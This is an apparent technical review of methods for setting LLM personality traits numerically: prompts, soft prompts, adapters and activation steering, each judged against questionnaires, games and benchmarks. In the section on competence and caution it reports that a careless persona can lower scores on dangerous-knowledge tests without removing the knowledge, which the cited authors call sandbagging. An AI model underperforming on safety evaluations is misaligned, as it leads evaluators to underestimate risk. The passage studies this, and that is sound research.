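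A benchmark of 33.3 is too easy, because a judge who always gives the same answer scores that only if the three answers are correct equally often. Otherwise, some constant answer scores higher. The prompts used whole numbers from 0 to 10. If every value is equally likely and "similar" is correct only for identical values, a judge who always picks the first agent scores 45.5. If "similar" also covers values one point apart, that judge scores 37.2. If it covers values up to two points apart, a judge who always answers "similar" scores 40.5. The conversations by Mistral's model scored 45.6, 47.0 and 47.4, all above these benchmarks, though only narrowly above 45.5. Llama 3's scores, from 35.4 to 40.8, are hard to distinguish from those of a constant answer.

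The ranking of the models also changed. Phi-4 came closest to the requested values on questionnaires, but every judge found Mistral's agents easier to tell apart in conversation, so a developer who chose a model by its questionnaire results would have picked the wrong one for this task.

### Support calls in French

In the test by Njifenjou and colleagues, nine volunteers (five computer scientists and four relatives) talked with the French customer service agent, which ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The agent had one of three profiles: "good", with every trait at its desirable extreme; "bad", the opposite; or "moderate", with every trait close to 0.5. Afterwards, the volunteers estimated each of the agent's traits from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and two smaller models made the same estimates from the transcripts.

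The mean squared error, which is the recovery error before taking the square root, was 0.155 for the volunteers and 0.086 for GPT-4o. Njifenjou and colleagues call these errors relatively low. But consider a judge who reads nothing and always answers 0.5. On the good and bad profiles every trait is off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25, and on the moderate profile the average is 0.004. If the three profiles were equally common, the total would be

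(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.004) / 3 = 0.168.

The volunteers did barely better than the judge who reads nothing, with a typical error of 39 points out of 100 compared with 41. GPT-4o's typical error was 29.

The task should also have been fairly easy. The three profiles run almost in a straight line from bad to good, so a judge could estimate all five traits from a single impression of how pleasant the agent was. The volunteers may have had particular trouble with conscientiousness. Njifenjou and colleagues measured agreement between the human and model judges with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was −0.01 for conscientiousness and only 0.23 for openness, the highest of the five traits. The overlap between the prompt's trait descriptions could be responsible.

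Although the volunteers couldn't estimate the vector well, they certainly noticed the bad agent. These are their average ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Profile | Experience | Efficiency | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.35 | 3.11 | 3.65 |
| Moderate | 4.52 | 4.44 | 4.37 |
| Good | 4.64 | 4.32 | 4.36 |

The volunteers rated the moderate profile slightly higher than the good one on efficiency and naturalness, although Njifenjou and colleagues write that the good profile consistently came out on top. With only 60 conversations, differences this small mean little. When people rated conversations between two copies of Llama, the moderate profile scored highest on all three measures. Setting every desirable trait to its maximum therefore had no clear advantage over a moderate profile, at least with these descriptions.

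Ratings of the user experience had a correlation of 0.86 with perceived agreeableness and 0.49 with perceived conscientiousness. None of the agents were kind but disorganised, or careful but cold, so the correlations are not enough to conclude that kindness matters more to customers than competence. Testing an agent with a vector such as (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) would have separated the two traits.

The same prompts worked much worse on other models. Njifenjou and colleagues replaced the Llama agent with Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B or Gemma 7B, kept Llama as the customer, and used only language models as judges. The errors rose to between 0.208 and 0.223, worse than always answering 0.5. With Llama as the judge, switching from the bad profile to the good one raised the Llama agent's experience rating from 1.61 to 3.95 but lowered the Gemma agent's from 2.74 to 2.29.

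### Cooperation and defection

Games offer a cleaner test than ratings, because a program can count the choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, a player gets these points:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting always pays more in a single round, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect.

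Besta and colleagues had GPT-4o play repeated games as each MBTI type. Before every round, the agents exchanged one message, which they could ignore when they acted. Thinking types defected in about 90% of the rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Feeling types in about 50%. Feeling types also changed their choice about twice as often as Thinking types.

A difference of 40 percentage points is large, but with only two settings per preference, the results don't show how behaviour changes between them. At a thinking score of 0.7, linear interpolation would predict defection in 78% of rounds, but a model that treats every score above 0.5 as "Thinking" would defect in 90%.

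Besta and colleagues also recorded how often agents did what their messages had announced. Introverts did so 54% of the time and extraverts 33%, which Besta and colleagues interpret as a difference in honesty. But this measure also depends on how often agents defect, because an agent that always promises to cooperate counts as honest only when it cooperates. With equal numbers of Thinking and Feeling types, the agents cooperated in about 30% of the rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extraverts' 33% is close to what they would score by always promising to cooperate, although it also covers other games. Introverts may have announced more of their defections.

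Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) tested a numerical trait vector in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*. They measured the Big Five scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the Big Five Inventory, averaging 20 runs. Each model then played 100 ten-round games against opponents with fixed strategies. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. "Tit for tat" cooperated first and then copied the model's last move, while "grim trigger" cooperated until the model defected and then always defected. The models played both without a personality prompt and with their own five scores in the prompt.

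When told their own personality scores, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated more with the random player and the constant defector, and earned fewer points. A model loses one point each time it cooperates with a constant defector, since it gets 0 instead of 1. The most likely reason for the change is that the prompt gave the model a high agreeableness score, about 4.3 out of 5, when it otherwise had no cue to treat the game as a matter of kindness. If the scores already described how the models act, stating them shouldn't have changed anything, so a baseline profile from a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what a model does when nobody mentions personality.

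GPT-5 was harder to exploit. Without a personality prompt, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Against a cooperative opponent, this earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points instead of 30. With its personality scores in the prompt, GPT-5 cooperated with friendly opponents almost all the time and gave up those two points, but its behaviour towards the opponent that always defected hardly changed.

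In the last experiment, Sakai and colleagues set one trait to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the most influence on cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little. This fits the MBTI result, because the Feeling preference is related to agreeableness in people, though not closely. The two settings were at very different distances from the baseline. GPT-4o's measured agreeableness was 4.27, so it could rise by only 0.73 but fall by 3.27. The experiment again left out intermediate values.

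Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, quotes the team's conclusion that none of the models was clearly exploitative, even under extreme settings, perhaps because of safety training. Sakai and colleagues report that personality prompts bias behaviour but do not reliably control it.

### Choosing the next task

Personality can also affect how agents decide what to do next. Newsham and Prince (2025) studied this in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* for their work on building fake office workers for decoy computer networks. An intruder is more likely to waste time on a decoy if its users behave like people.

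The experiment used 500 generated daily schedules with tasks such as email, meetings, lunch and reading. An agent picked one task at a time until it had done them all. Its prompt either described a person at the high or low end of one Big Five trait (for example, "an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public") or didn't mention personality.

With GPT-4o, the order of tasks changed with personality largely as expected. Conscientious agents moved email, planning and meetings forward, while unconscientious ones put personal time and social media first. Extraverted agents moved teamwork and calls forward, while introverted ones preferred reading and time for reflection. The prompt contained no instructions to favour these tasks.

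Newsham and Prince also measured how far each agent departed from the original list. The edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one order into the other, here scaled so that 0 means the same order:

| Personality in GPT-4o's prompt | Edit distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Low neuroticism | 0.46 |
| High conscientiousness | 0.60 |
| High extraversion | 0.79 |
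| Low extraversion | 0.81 |
| Low conscientiousness | 0.89 |

All ten personality prompts moved the task order significantly further from the list than the prompt without a personality did. Even the prompt for a calm person nearly doubled the distance, although calm people have no obvious reason to rearrange their day. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from playing any character at all. The two extraversion prompts also produced almost the same distance, even though they favoured different tasks. Which tasks moved is better evidence of trait control than how far the order moved, but Newsham and Prince analysed this in detail only for conscientiousness and extraversion.

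GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly followed the list in any condition. Its distance was 0.78 with no personality and between 0.80 and 0.86 with one. Most of these differences were statistically significant, because 500 schedules are enough to detect very small effects, but few users would notice them.

A company that uses an agent to work through a queue of tasks may not want the agent's personality to change the order of the work. If the tasks were already in a sensible order, an outgoing personality that seemed to affect only tone could delay a report that someone needs by noon.

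### Competence and caution

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) report the widest side effects in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They used the trait adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues to set one trait at a time to a low, medium or high level, then gave the models standard tests. One of these, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Others cover common misconceptions, moral judgement, knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

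Low conscientiousness reduced performance the most. The three models that Fitz and colleagues discuss in most detail, GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, lost 20 to 40 percentage points on the safety tests and did substantially worse on MMLU. High conscientiousness helped a little on some tests. On questions about duties and obligations, GPT-4.1 gained 3.5 points and Llama 3 gained 6.9, while Llama 4's score fell slightly.

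Other traits had smaller effects. High extraversion lowered scores on the test of misconceptions by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3, but changed general knowledge scores little. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3's score on everyday moral judgement by 10.5 points but affected GPT-4.1 much less. A personality setting can change a model's competence and caution as well as its tone.

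The reason a model with low conscientiousness gives wrong answers is less clear. The prompt describes someone extremely careless and tells the model to respond accordingly, so a wrong answer may mean that the model is playing the role well, not that it has lost any knowledge. The distinction hardly matters to a student who asks a deliberately scatterbrained tutor about chemistry, since the answer is wrong either way, but it matters a great deal to safety evaluators. A careless persona may lower a model's score on dangerous knowledge without removing that knowledge, so someone who tests the model only under that persona could underestimate the risk. Fitz and colleagues raise this possibility and call it "sandbagging", which means performing below one's ability.

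Fitz and colleagues also combined several undesirable traits, including low conscientiousness, in a single profile. Scores on everyday moral judgement fell by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 for Llama 3, but their MMLU scores fell by less than 3. Low conscientiousness alone had reduced general knowledge scores far more. The other traits may have weakened the effect of low conscientiousness, since models generally respond less to each trait when a prompt sets several. Whatever the reason, a developer can't predict the harm to performance from a full vector by adding up the harm from each trait.

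Besta and colleagues, by contrast, report that scores on standard tests such as BIG-Bench barely changed under their MBTI prompts. They suspect that personality has little effect on answers to factual questions. The choice of personalities may explain the difference better. MBTI descriptions are generally flattering, and none of the 16 types is described as negligent, whereas the low end of conscientiousness is a list of faults. If so, the danger lies in particular regions of the trait space, far from the calm, orderly assistant described in the first section.

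Fitz and colleagues recommend high conscientiousness and openness with medium agreeableness and extraversion as a default. Setting all five traits to medium also raised GPT-4.1's score on misconceptions by 3.9 points and barely reduced its knowledge score. But they used only one style of prompt, and they acknowledge that small changes in wording could change the results considerably. The experiments also don't show at what trait level accuracy starts to fall. A conscientiousness of 0.3 might lower the score by a few points or by most of the 40, so anyone who offers users a personality slider should run standard accuracy tests at several positions, especially near the bottom.

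### When answers and actions come apart

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, a model decided how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, was told that the user disagreed, and then answered again. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

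Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, at 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

This part of the study is weaker evidence about steering than it seems. Han and colleagues compared repeated runs of each model under default prompts to see whether runs with slightly higher agreeableness scores also had more sycophancy. Such scores vary little between runs. In the experiment by Sakai and colleagues, the standard deviation over 20 runs was between 0.11 and 0.39, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 among people. If most of that variation is noise, it can't predict behaviour, even though deliberately changing a model's personality might affect its behaviour strongly.

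Han and colleagues also prompted the models to be agreeable, in three different styles, and measured both their questionnaire scores and their sycophancy. They then used logistic regression to test how well each measurement predicted whether a model had received the agreeable prompt. The agreeableness score was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 3.95, which means that an increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that the model had received the prompt by about 52 (e^3.95). Sycophancy had almost no predictive value, with a coefficient of 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. One of the three prompt styles did have a significant effect on sycophancy, but it was small, with a coefficient of 0.32. A prompt for high self-regulation had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

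A personality prompt can also change defection rates, reorder a working day and lower a safety test score by 20 points. The direction of the change may partly explain why these results differ from those of Han and colleagues. They raised agreeableness in models that were probably already agreeable, whereas the damage that Fitz and colleagues found came mostly from lowering conscientiousness. An agreeable model has little room to behave more agreeably, even if its questionnaire answers can still move from 4 to 5.

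The tasks also differ in how closely they match the words of the prompt. The adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues use for agreeableness include "cooperative", and the Prisoner's Dilemma offers a choice labelled "cooperate". Someone "extremely careless" makes mistakes in a test almost by definition. But no adjective for agreeableness directly describes changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. In people, kindness and giving way tend to go together, perhaps because the same disposition lies behind both. A model that follows the words of its prompt could be kind without giving way.

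None of the studies tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by giving one model the same trait vector and a series of tasks that resemble the wording of the prompt less and less. If the explanation is right, the effect should weaken along the series. For now, developers need to test the behaviour they care about directly, because a questionnaire score of 4.8 for agreeableness is not a reason to expect either more patience with rude customers or more flattery.

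Han and colleagues studied only models that answer without reasoning first, so their result may not apply to many of the newest models. A model that reasons could apply its personality to a situation that the prompt doesn't mention, or it could work out the best answer and ignore its personality. GPT-5's caution towards the player that always defected looks like the second, although Sakai and colleagues set its reasoning to the minimum.

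### Whether the personality lasts

A prompt describing a personality usually appears only once, at the start of a conversation. A 150-word description makes up nearly all of the input at the first message, but less than 5% of it once the conversation has reached 3,000 words. Its influence doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion, because the model's earlier replies are also part of the input, and replies that are in character help to keep the model in character. A reply that is out of character can also make the next one more likely to be out of character too.

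Cho and Cheong tested whether the agents' personalities persisted through the 20-turn conversations described above. They used three methods to compare each agent's tenth message with its first nine joined together. The simplest, cosine similarity, gave 0.999 for all three models. A method that compares meaning gave about 0.5. PersonaCLR, which compares the style of characters' speech, gave between 0.79 and 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. Cho and Cheong conclude that the agents kept their personalities while varying their words.

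High similarity between turns is weak evidence of a stable personality. Two messages by the same model about the same holiday will resemble each other whatever its personality. Every model also scored 0.999, which leaves almost no room for a change to show. Cho and Cheong trained their version of PersonaCLR on Japanese dialogue and then applied it to English, where its scores may mean something different.

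An invented example shows how a requested personality could fade unnoticed. A developer requests an extraversion of 30 from a model whose baseline is 75. The model starts at 35 and becomes 4 points more extraverted with each message, so by the tenth it has reached 71, close to its baseline. A text comparison could easily give it a high score for consistency, because it is still talking to the same partner about the same trip in the same kind of sentences.

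Cho and Cheong do not report the similarity between messages from agents with different vectors. If an agent's last message has a similarity of 0.80 with its own earlier messages and 0.79 with those of an agent with the opposite personality on the same topic, then the 0.80 provides almost no information about personality.

Han and colleagues note that the effects of a persona often weaken over long interactions. Fitz and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kenneth Li and others in which models followed their initial instructions less closely as a conversation went on, and simple safeguards halved this drift. Neither finding shows how quickly a particular trait returns to its baseline, or whether extreme values fade faster than moderate ones.

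An obvious remedy for drift is to repeat the trait description. Newsham and Prince did this in their planning experiment by starting every decision with a new prompt that had the personality at the top. Their agents therefore had little opportunity to drift, so the results can't show how long the effect of a single prompt would have lasted. Repeating the description also makes every request longer and may cause the model to overplay the character.

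To measure how well a personality persists, a developer could run the same long conversation with several trait vectors and with no personality prompt, then have judges rate single messages from turns such as 1, 20 and 100. The judges should see the messages in random order and not know the turn or the vector. If the ratings for different vectors are closer together by turn 100, the personality is fading, even if each agent's messages remain similar to one another.

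## Soft prompts, adapters and activation steering compared with text prompts

A developer with access to a model's internals can specify a personality without describing it in words. A small trained network can convert the five numbers of a trait vector directly into numbers the model can use at its input or inside its layers. In one recent comparison, this method had half the recovery error of text prompts. However, most commercial models don't offer the access it requires, and people can't read the resulting instruction.

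### Training a soft prompt

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, use an encoder, a small neural network that turns a trait vector into a soft prompt. (Cho and Cheong also wrote Big5-Scaler, the text template with scores out of 100.) The encoder takes five values from 0 to 100 and returns 64 embeddings, s₁ to s₆₄, which go in front of the embeddings of the ordinary text:

model input = [s₁, …, s₆₄, embeddings of the text]

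In Llama 3 8B each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the encoder turns the five values into 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers. The output changes smoothly with the input, so an extraversion of 37 gives a slightly different soft prompt from an extraversion of 38. Training at this stage adjusts only the encoder and leaves the language model's weights fixed.

The encoder needs examples of how people with a given trait vector write. Cho and colleagues collected about 46,000. Roughly 30,000 come from Big5-Chat, a dataset of dialogues in which the speaker is high or low in one trait, and the team labelled the other four traits as neutral. The remaining 16,000 are Reddit comments by people whose Big Five scores are known, each with the comment it replied to. If b is the writer's trait vector, x the earlier comment and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the real reply, the dialogue loss is

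L_dial = −Σ log p(yₖ | b, x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

This loss is small when the model, given the soft prompt, assigns a high probability to the real reply. Training adjusts the encoder in small steps to reduce the loss.

Replies alone are a weak guide to personality, since a two-line comment about a film could come from almost anyone. The team therefore also trained the encoder on questionnaires. They had no human answers for every possible trait vector, so they worked backwards from the scoring key. For a requested trait value b, let p = b/100. On a questionnaire with M possible answers, the target answer is

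round(1 + (M − 1)p) for an ordinary item
round(M − (M − 1)p) for a reverse-keyed item

Suppose the requested extraversion is 30 out of 100 and there are five possible answers. The target for "is talkative" is round(2.2) = 2, and the target for "tends to be quiet" is round(3.8) = 4. With the second answer reverse-scored, the average is 2, or 25 out of 100, so rounding alone lowers the score by five points.

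The survey loss is small when the model gives the target digit a high probability. The survey items come from the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the IPIP-NEO-120, and the targets come from 200 random trait vectors. Training uses only the dialogue loss for the first 300 steps, then 0.6 L_dial + 0.4 L_surv for the rest of the 3,000 steps.

### Making the replies more natural

The soft prompt made the model's writing less natural, so Cho and colleagues added another stage, which leaves the encoder unchanged. For each of 200 random trait vectors, the model wrote five candidate replies. Llama 3.1 70B then rated the naturalness ν of each reply from 0 to 100 and estimated the speaker's trait vector. The reward for a reply is

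r = ν − λ × RMSE(estimated vector, requested vector)

with λ = 1. A reply with a naturalness of 75 and an estimated personality 20 points from the request gets 55. An equally natural reply that is 35 points off gets 40.

The best and worst of the five candidates form a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs, raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. If Δ(y) is the change in the log-probability of reply y since the start of this stage, the loss for one pair is

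−log σ(β[Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

The method keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which adds the product BA of two much thinner matrices to a large weight matrix W. B and A contain far fewer numbers than W, so they take less compute to train and less space to store.

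### Adapters inside the layers

A soft prompt enters only at the model's input. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *PsychAdapter*, feed the trait scores into nearly every layer instead. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, each layer lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. PsychAdapter puts a dummy token at the start of the text and computes its contents separately for each layer l except the last:

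hₗ = pWₗ

Here p is the list of five trait scores and Wₗ is a matrix learned in training. The scores are in standard deviations from the average, so (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) specifies a writer who is extremely extraverted and average on the other four traits. When the model processes later tokens, it can use hₗ as it would a real word. The adapter adds 55,296 numbers to Google's Gemma 2B, which has about two billion.

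Vu and colleagues trained the adapter on 500,000 tweets and 681,288 blog posts. They didn't have the writers' test results, so they used an older program to estimate each post's personality scores from its words. Two personality psychologists read sets of generated posts at three levels of a trait and matched 87.3% of the sets to the right level, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The levels were very far apart, at −3, 0 and +3 standard deviations. Only about one person in 740 scores above +3 on a normally distributed trait.

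A test with five levels, 1.5 standard deviations apart, is more relevant to continuous control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the right level for 73.0% of the sets from Gemma 2B and 67.6% of those from Llama 3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. The adapter clearly produces intermediate levels, but the steps between them are still large. If people's scores on a 1-to-5 scale have a standard deviation of 0.7, as assumed earlier, each step is about 26 points out of 100.

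The adapter also reproduces the habits of the people who wrote the training texts. The highly extraverted posts it generates are largely about parties, drinking and friends, and more than 40% of the blog authors were between 13 and 17 years old. A bank that wanted an outgoing assistant would have to train the adapter on different texts.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models*, change the model's weights. Their method, Dynamic Personality Generation (DPG), uses a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. In the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens, it generates the two matrices of a LoRA adapter:

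output = Wx + BAx, with A and B computed from x

where x is the input to that part of the layer. The original DPG doesn't avoid text completely. The developer writes the five scores, from −5 to 5, in the prompt, and they reach the hypernetwork as part of x. The training data are dialogues by characters from novels, films and television, which GPT-4 had rated on the Big Five.

The researchers tested DPG with Llama 2 7B on 64 new combinations of traits. The average distance between the requested vector and GPT-4's rating of the replies was 3.83. If the error is divided equally among the five traits, that is about 3.83/√5 ≈ 1.7 points per trait on a scale ten points wide, or 17% of the range. GPT-4 with a text prompt had a distance of 6.21, or about 28% of the range per trait.

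Most of this advantage came from a confusing text prompt, which named an existing character and included sample dialogues that could contradict the requested scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the character, GPT-4's distance fell to 4.53, compared with 3.92 for DPG with a neutral name, so about three quarters of the gap disappeared. DPG was also trained on data labelled by GPT-4, the same model that later scored it.

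### Finding a steering direction

Activation steering needs no extra network once the directions are known. While the model runs, the program changes a layer's internal numbers h to

h′ = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction for trait i and αᵢ is its strength. Researchers have found the directions in several ways.

For each end of each trait, *PERSONA* (2026) uses a language model to write five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The model to be steered answers the same questions under both. The steering direction is its average internal activity under the encouraging instructions minus its average under the suppressing ones.

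*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* trains a classifier to tell the internal activity for high-trait texts from that for low-trait texts, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. To choose a layer for each trait, it calculates the Fisher ratio

(μ_high − μ_low)² / (σ²_high + σ²_low)

from the means and variances of the two groups along the direction. The layer with the highest ratio separates high from low most clearly.

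Both methods learn only from the ends of a trait. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, also used the values in between. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and give a short explanation of every answer. They then used the explanations as character descriptions and recorded the model's internal activity a while it answered unrelated questions in character. Linear regression gave the direction w that best predicted each character's trait score s:

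s ≈ w · a + b

### Setting the strength

A direction doesn't tell a developer what α should be for an extraversion of 70. For the steering baseline in their comparison, Cho and colleagues used the rule

αᵢ = c(2bᵢ/100 − 1)

which gives −c for a request of 0, nothing for 50, and +c for 100. But adding nothing leaves the model as it was. If its baseline extraversion is 75, a request for 50 produces 75.

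A developer could instead measure the score at several strengths and read off the α that gives the requested value. *PERSONA* reports such measurements for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4.1 mini scoring the replies from 0 to 100:

| Direction | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
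| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Linear interpolation gives α ≈ 0.62 for an outgoing score of 70 and α ≈ 1.48 for a nervous score of 70. The same α therefore produces quite different scores for different traits, and no strength in the table makes this model more than slightly self-interested. Changing several traits together would shift these values, because the directions would interfere with each other.

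The steering strength, α, also has an upper limit, because steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. Frising and Balcells got gibberish when α was above 0.4 or below −0.4, while other teams used values of 4 or more. These values aren't comparable, because the teams' direction vectors have different lengths and are added at different places in the model.

### Text prompts against the other routes

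Cho and colleagues compared all these routes on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B, three open models released in 2024. They gave each steered model two questionnaires that they had kept out of training, the Ten Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) and the BFI-2. These are the recovery errors for 25 random trait vectors, where always answering 50 would give about 28.9:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 13B |
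|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt (Big5-Scaler) | 20.7 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| Activation steering | 28.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 28.8 | 39.8 | 27.3 |
| DPG | 28.5 | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 |

FATE-5 halved the text prompt's error on every model. There is little room left for improvement on the BFI-2, because rounding each answer to a whole number alone causes an error of about 7.2. FATE-5's correlations between requested and measured values were 0.97 to 0.99, while the text prompt's ranged from 0.65 to 0.94 depending on the model and the wording of the questions.

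For the conversation test, pairs of agents with random trait vectors talked for ten turns about topics such as a stressful deadline or a disagreement with a friend. Evaluators chose which agent showed more of the trait that the topic was meant to bring out, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. They also rated how natural the dialogue was, on a scale converted to 0–100. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B from human raters and from three language models acting as judges:

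| Method | Trait accuracy (people) | Naturalness (people) | Trait accuracy (AI judges) | Naturalness (AI judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 73.3 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 39.4 |
| Activation steering | 78.5 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 2.6 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 14.7 |
| DPG | 69.9 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 43.0 |

The human ratings of trait accuracy aren't precise enough to rank the methods reliably. Fifty-nine people took part, but they read only ten dialogues per method, so a single dialogue that everyone misjudged would lower a method's score by ten points. That is more than the gap between the highest score (78.7) and the lowest (69.9). Activation steering's naturalness score, however, is much too low for one such dialogue to explain.

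People found the dialogues produced with the text prompt the most natural. The AI judges slightly preferred FATE-5 on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but on Gemma 2 they gave the text prompt 54.1 and FATE-5 only 39.1. FATE-5 therefore reduces fluency on at least some models, even after the stage meant to correct this.

The other methods also rank differently on the two tests. On Llama 3, agents made with activation steering or PsychAdapter gave questionnaire answers that reflected almost nothing of the requested vectors, yet the AI judges could usually tell from conversation which agent had more of a trait. The text prompt did better on the questionnaires and worse in conversation. Perhaps changing the model's internals strongly affects its tone but disrupts its ability to pick a suitable number on a questionnaire.

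### Which parts of FATE-5 matter

Cho and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time on Llama 3 8B and had the AI judges score the dialogues again:

| Version | Trait accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3 | 43.0 |
| No DPO stage | 71.3 | 37.5 |
| No survey loss | 51.3 | 34.2 |
| Text prompt instead of encoder, with DPO | 60.0 | 48.8 |
| Text prompt instead of encoder, no DPO | 69.0 | 46.2 |
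| Copying the best replies instead of DPO | 69.7 | 41.3 |
| No trait term in the reward (λ = 0) | 62.7 | 19.4 |
| Double trait term (λ = 2) | 78.7 | 32.5 |

Without the survey loss, judges did little better than chance at recognising the trait in conversation. This is the best evidence that training on questionnaires affected the model's conversation as well as its questionnaire answers.

FATE-5's advantage may come mostly from its training data rather than the soft prompt itself. PsychAdapter and DPG, trained on the same dialogues but no questionnaires, reached 77.0 and 66.7, while a soft prompt trained the same way reached only 51.3. Adding the survey loss to PsychAdapter would test this directly, but the team didn't try it.

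The text prompt in this table, which is different from Big5-Scaler, labels each score with a level and describes low scorers as well as high ones. For example, it describes a conscientiousness of 20 as "spontaneous, flexible, and less structured". It beat Big5-Scaler on both trait accuracy (69.0 against 63.7) and naturalness (46.2 against 39.4), and scored higher than FATE-5 on naturalness. It trailed FATE-5 by 6.3 points on trait accuracy, but even that gap could be partly chance, because with 100 dialogues per method the standard error of a trait accuracy near 70 is roughly 4.6 points. Cho and colleagues give no recovery error for this prompt, so it is unclear how much of FATE-5's precision a better-written text prompt could match.

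With λ = 0, the dialogues became much less natural even though the reward was for naturalness alone. The judge rated naturalness on a five-point scale, so all five candidates often tied and produced no preference pair. Only 37 of the 200 trait vectors gave a usable pair, compared with 198 when the reward included the trait term. With λ = 2 there were enough pairs, and the traits became clearer while the dialogue became less natural, as expected.

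### Doubts about the comparison

The team built its own versions of the competing methods because no official version fitted this task, and these versions differ from the originals. Its PsychAdapter adds vectors to the middle half of the layers instead of using a dummy token, and its DPG receives the five numbers directly instead of through the prompt. Its steering acts on the middle half of the layers, while *PERSONA* changes only one layer. Steering many layers at once could easily explain some of the garbled dialogue. In the team's favour, it gave the trained methods the same dialogues and number of training steps, and it tuned the strength of each method while excluding settings that produced broken text.

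The error for text prompts depends heavily on the test. Cho and Cheong (2025) measured errors of about 31 points for Llama 3 8B with the simple version of Big5-Scaler. In the new comparison, which used different questionnaires and a different way of asking the questions, the same model had an error of 20.7 points with a Big5-Scaler prompt. This difference of about 10 points is as large as FATE-5's advantage.

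The held-out questionnaires are not completely new to FATE-5 either. The BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI, which the survey loss uses, so many of its questions resemble those in training. The researchers did change the questions from requiring a single digit to a more conversational style, which makes simple memorisation less likely. Trait accuracy in this study only requires a judge to rank two agents correctly. A stricter test would have judges estimate the full trait vector from dialogues and compare it with the requested one.

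For developers, the most important caveat may be model size, because the comparison covers only models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and larger models generally follow text prompts better. For example, GPT-4o's extraversion scores covered almost the whole scale under the nine-level adjective prompts. The gap between text prompts and FATE-5 could therefore be much smaller on a current large model, though nobody has measured it.

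### The steering papers' own results

Researchers who work on activation steering report far better results for it than the FATE-5 comparison found. *PERSONA* tests its steering method on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per trait. The paper adds the scores for the high and low ends of each trait, so the maximum is 10. With Llama 3 8B, steering averaged 9.60, and fine-tuning, which changes the model by training it on examples, averaged 9.61.

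Text prompts did almost as well as steering. The portrait method of Jiang and colleagues, in which the model first writes a description of the person, averaged 9.43, and a prompt with a single adjective averaged 8.39. Steering beat the portrait method mainly on openness (9.81 against 9.21), and the two scored almost the same on extraversion. The benchmark tests only the high and low ends of each trait, one trait at a time, so it doesn't test whether steering could produce a combination of trait scores such as (50, 90, 30, 70, 10).

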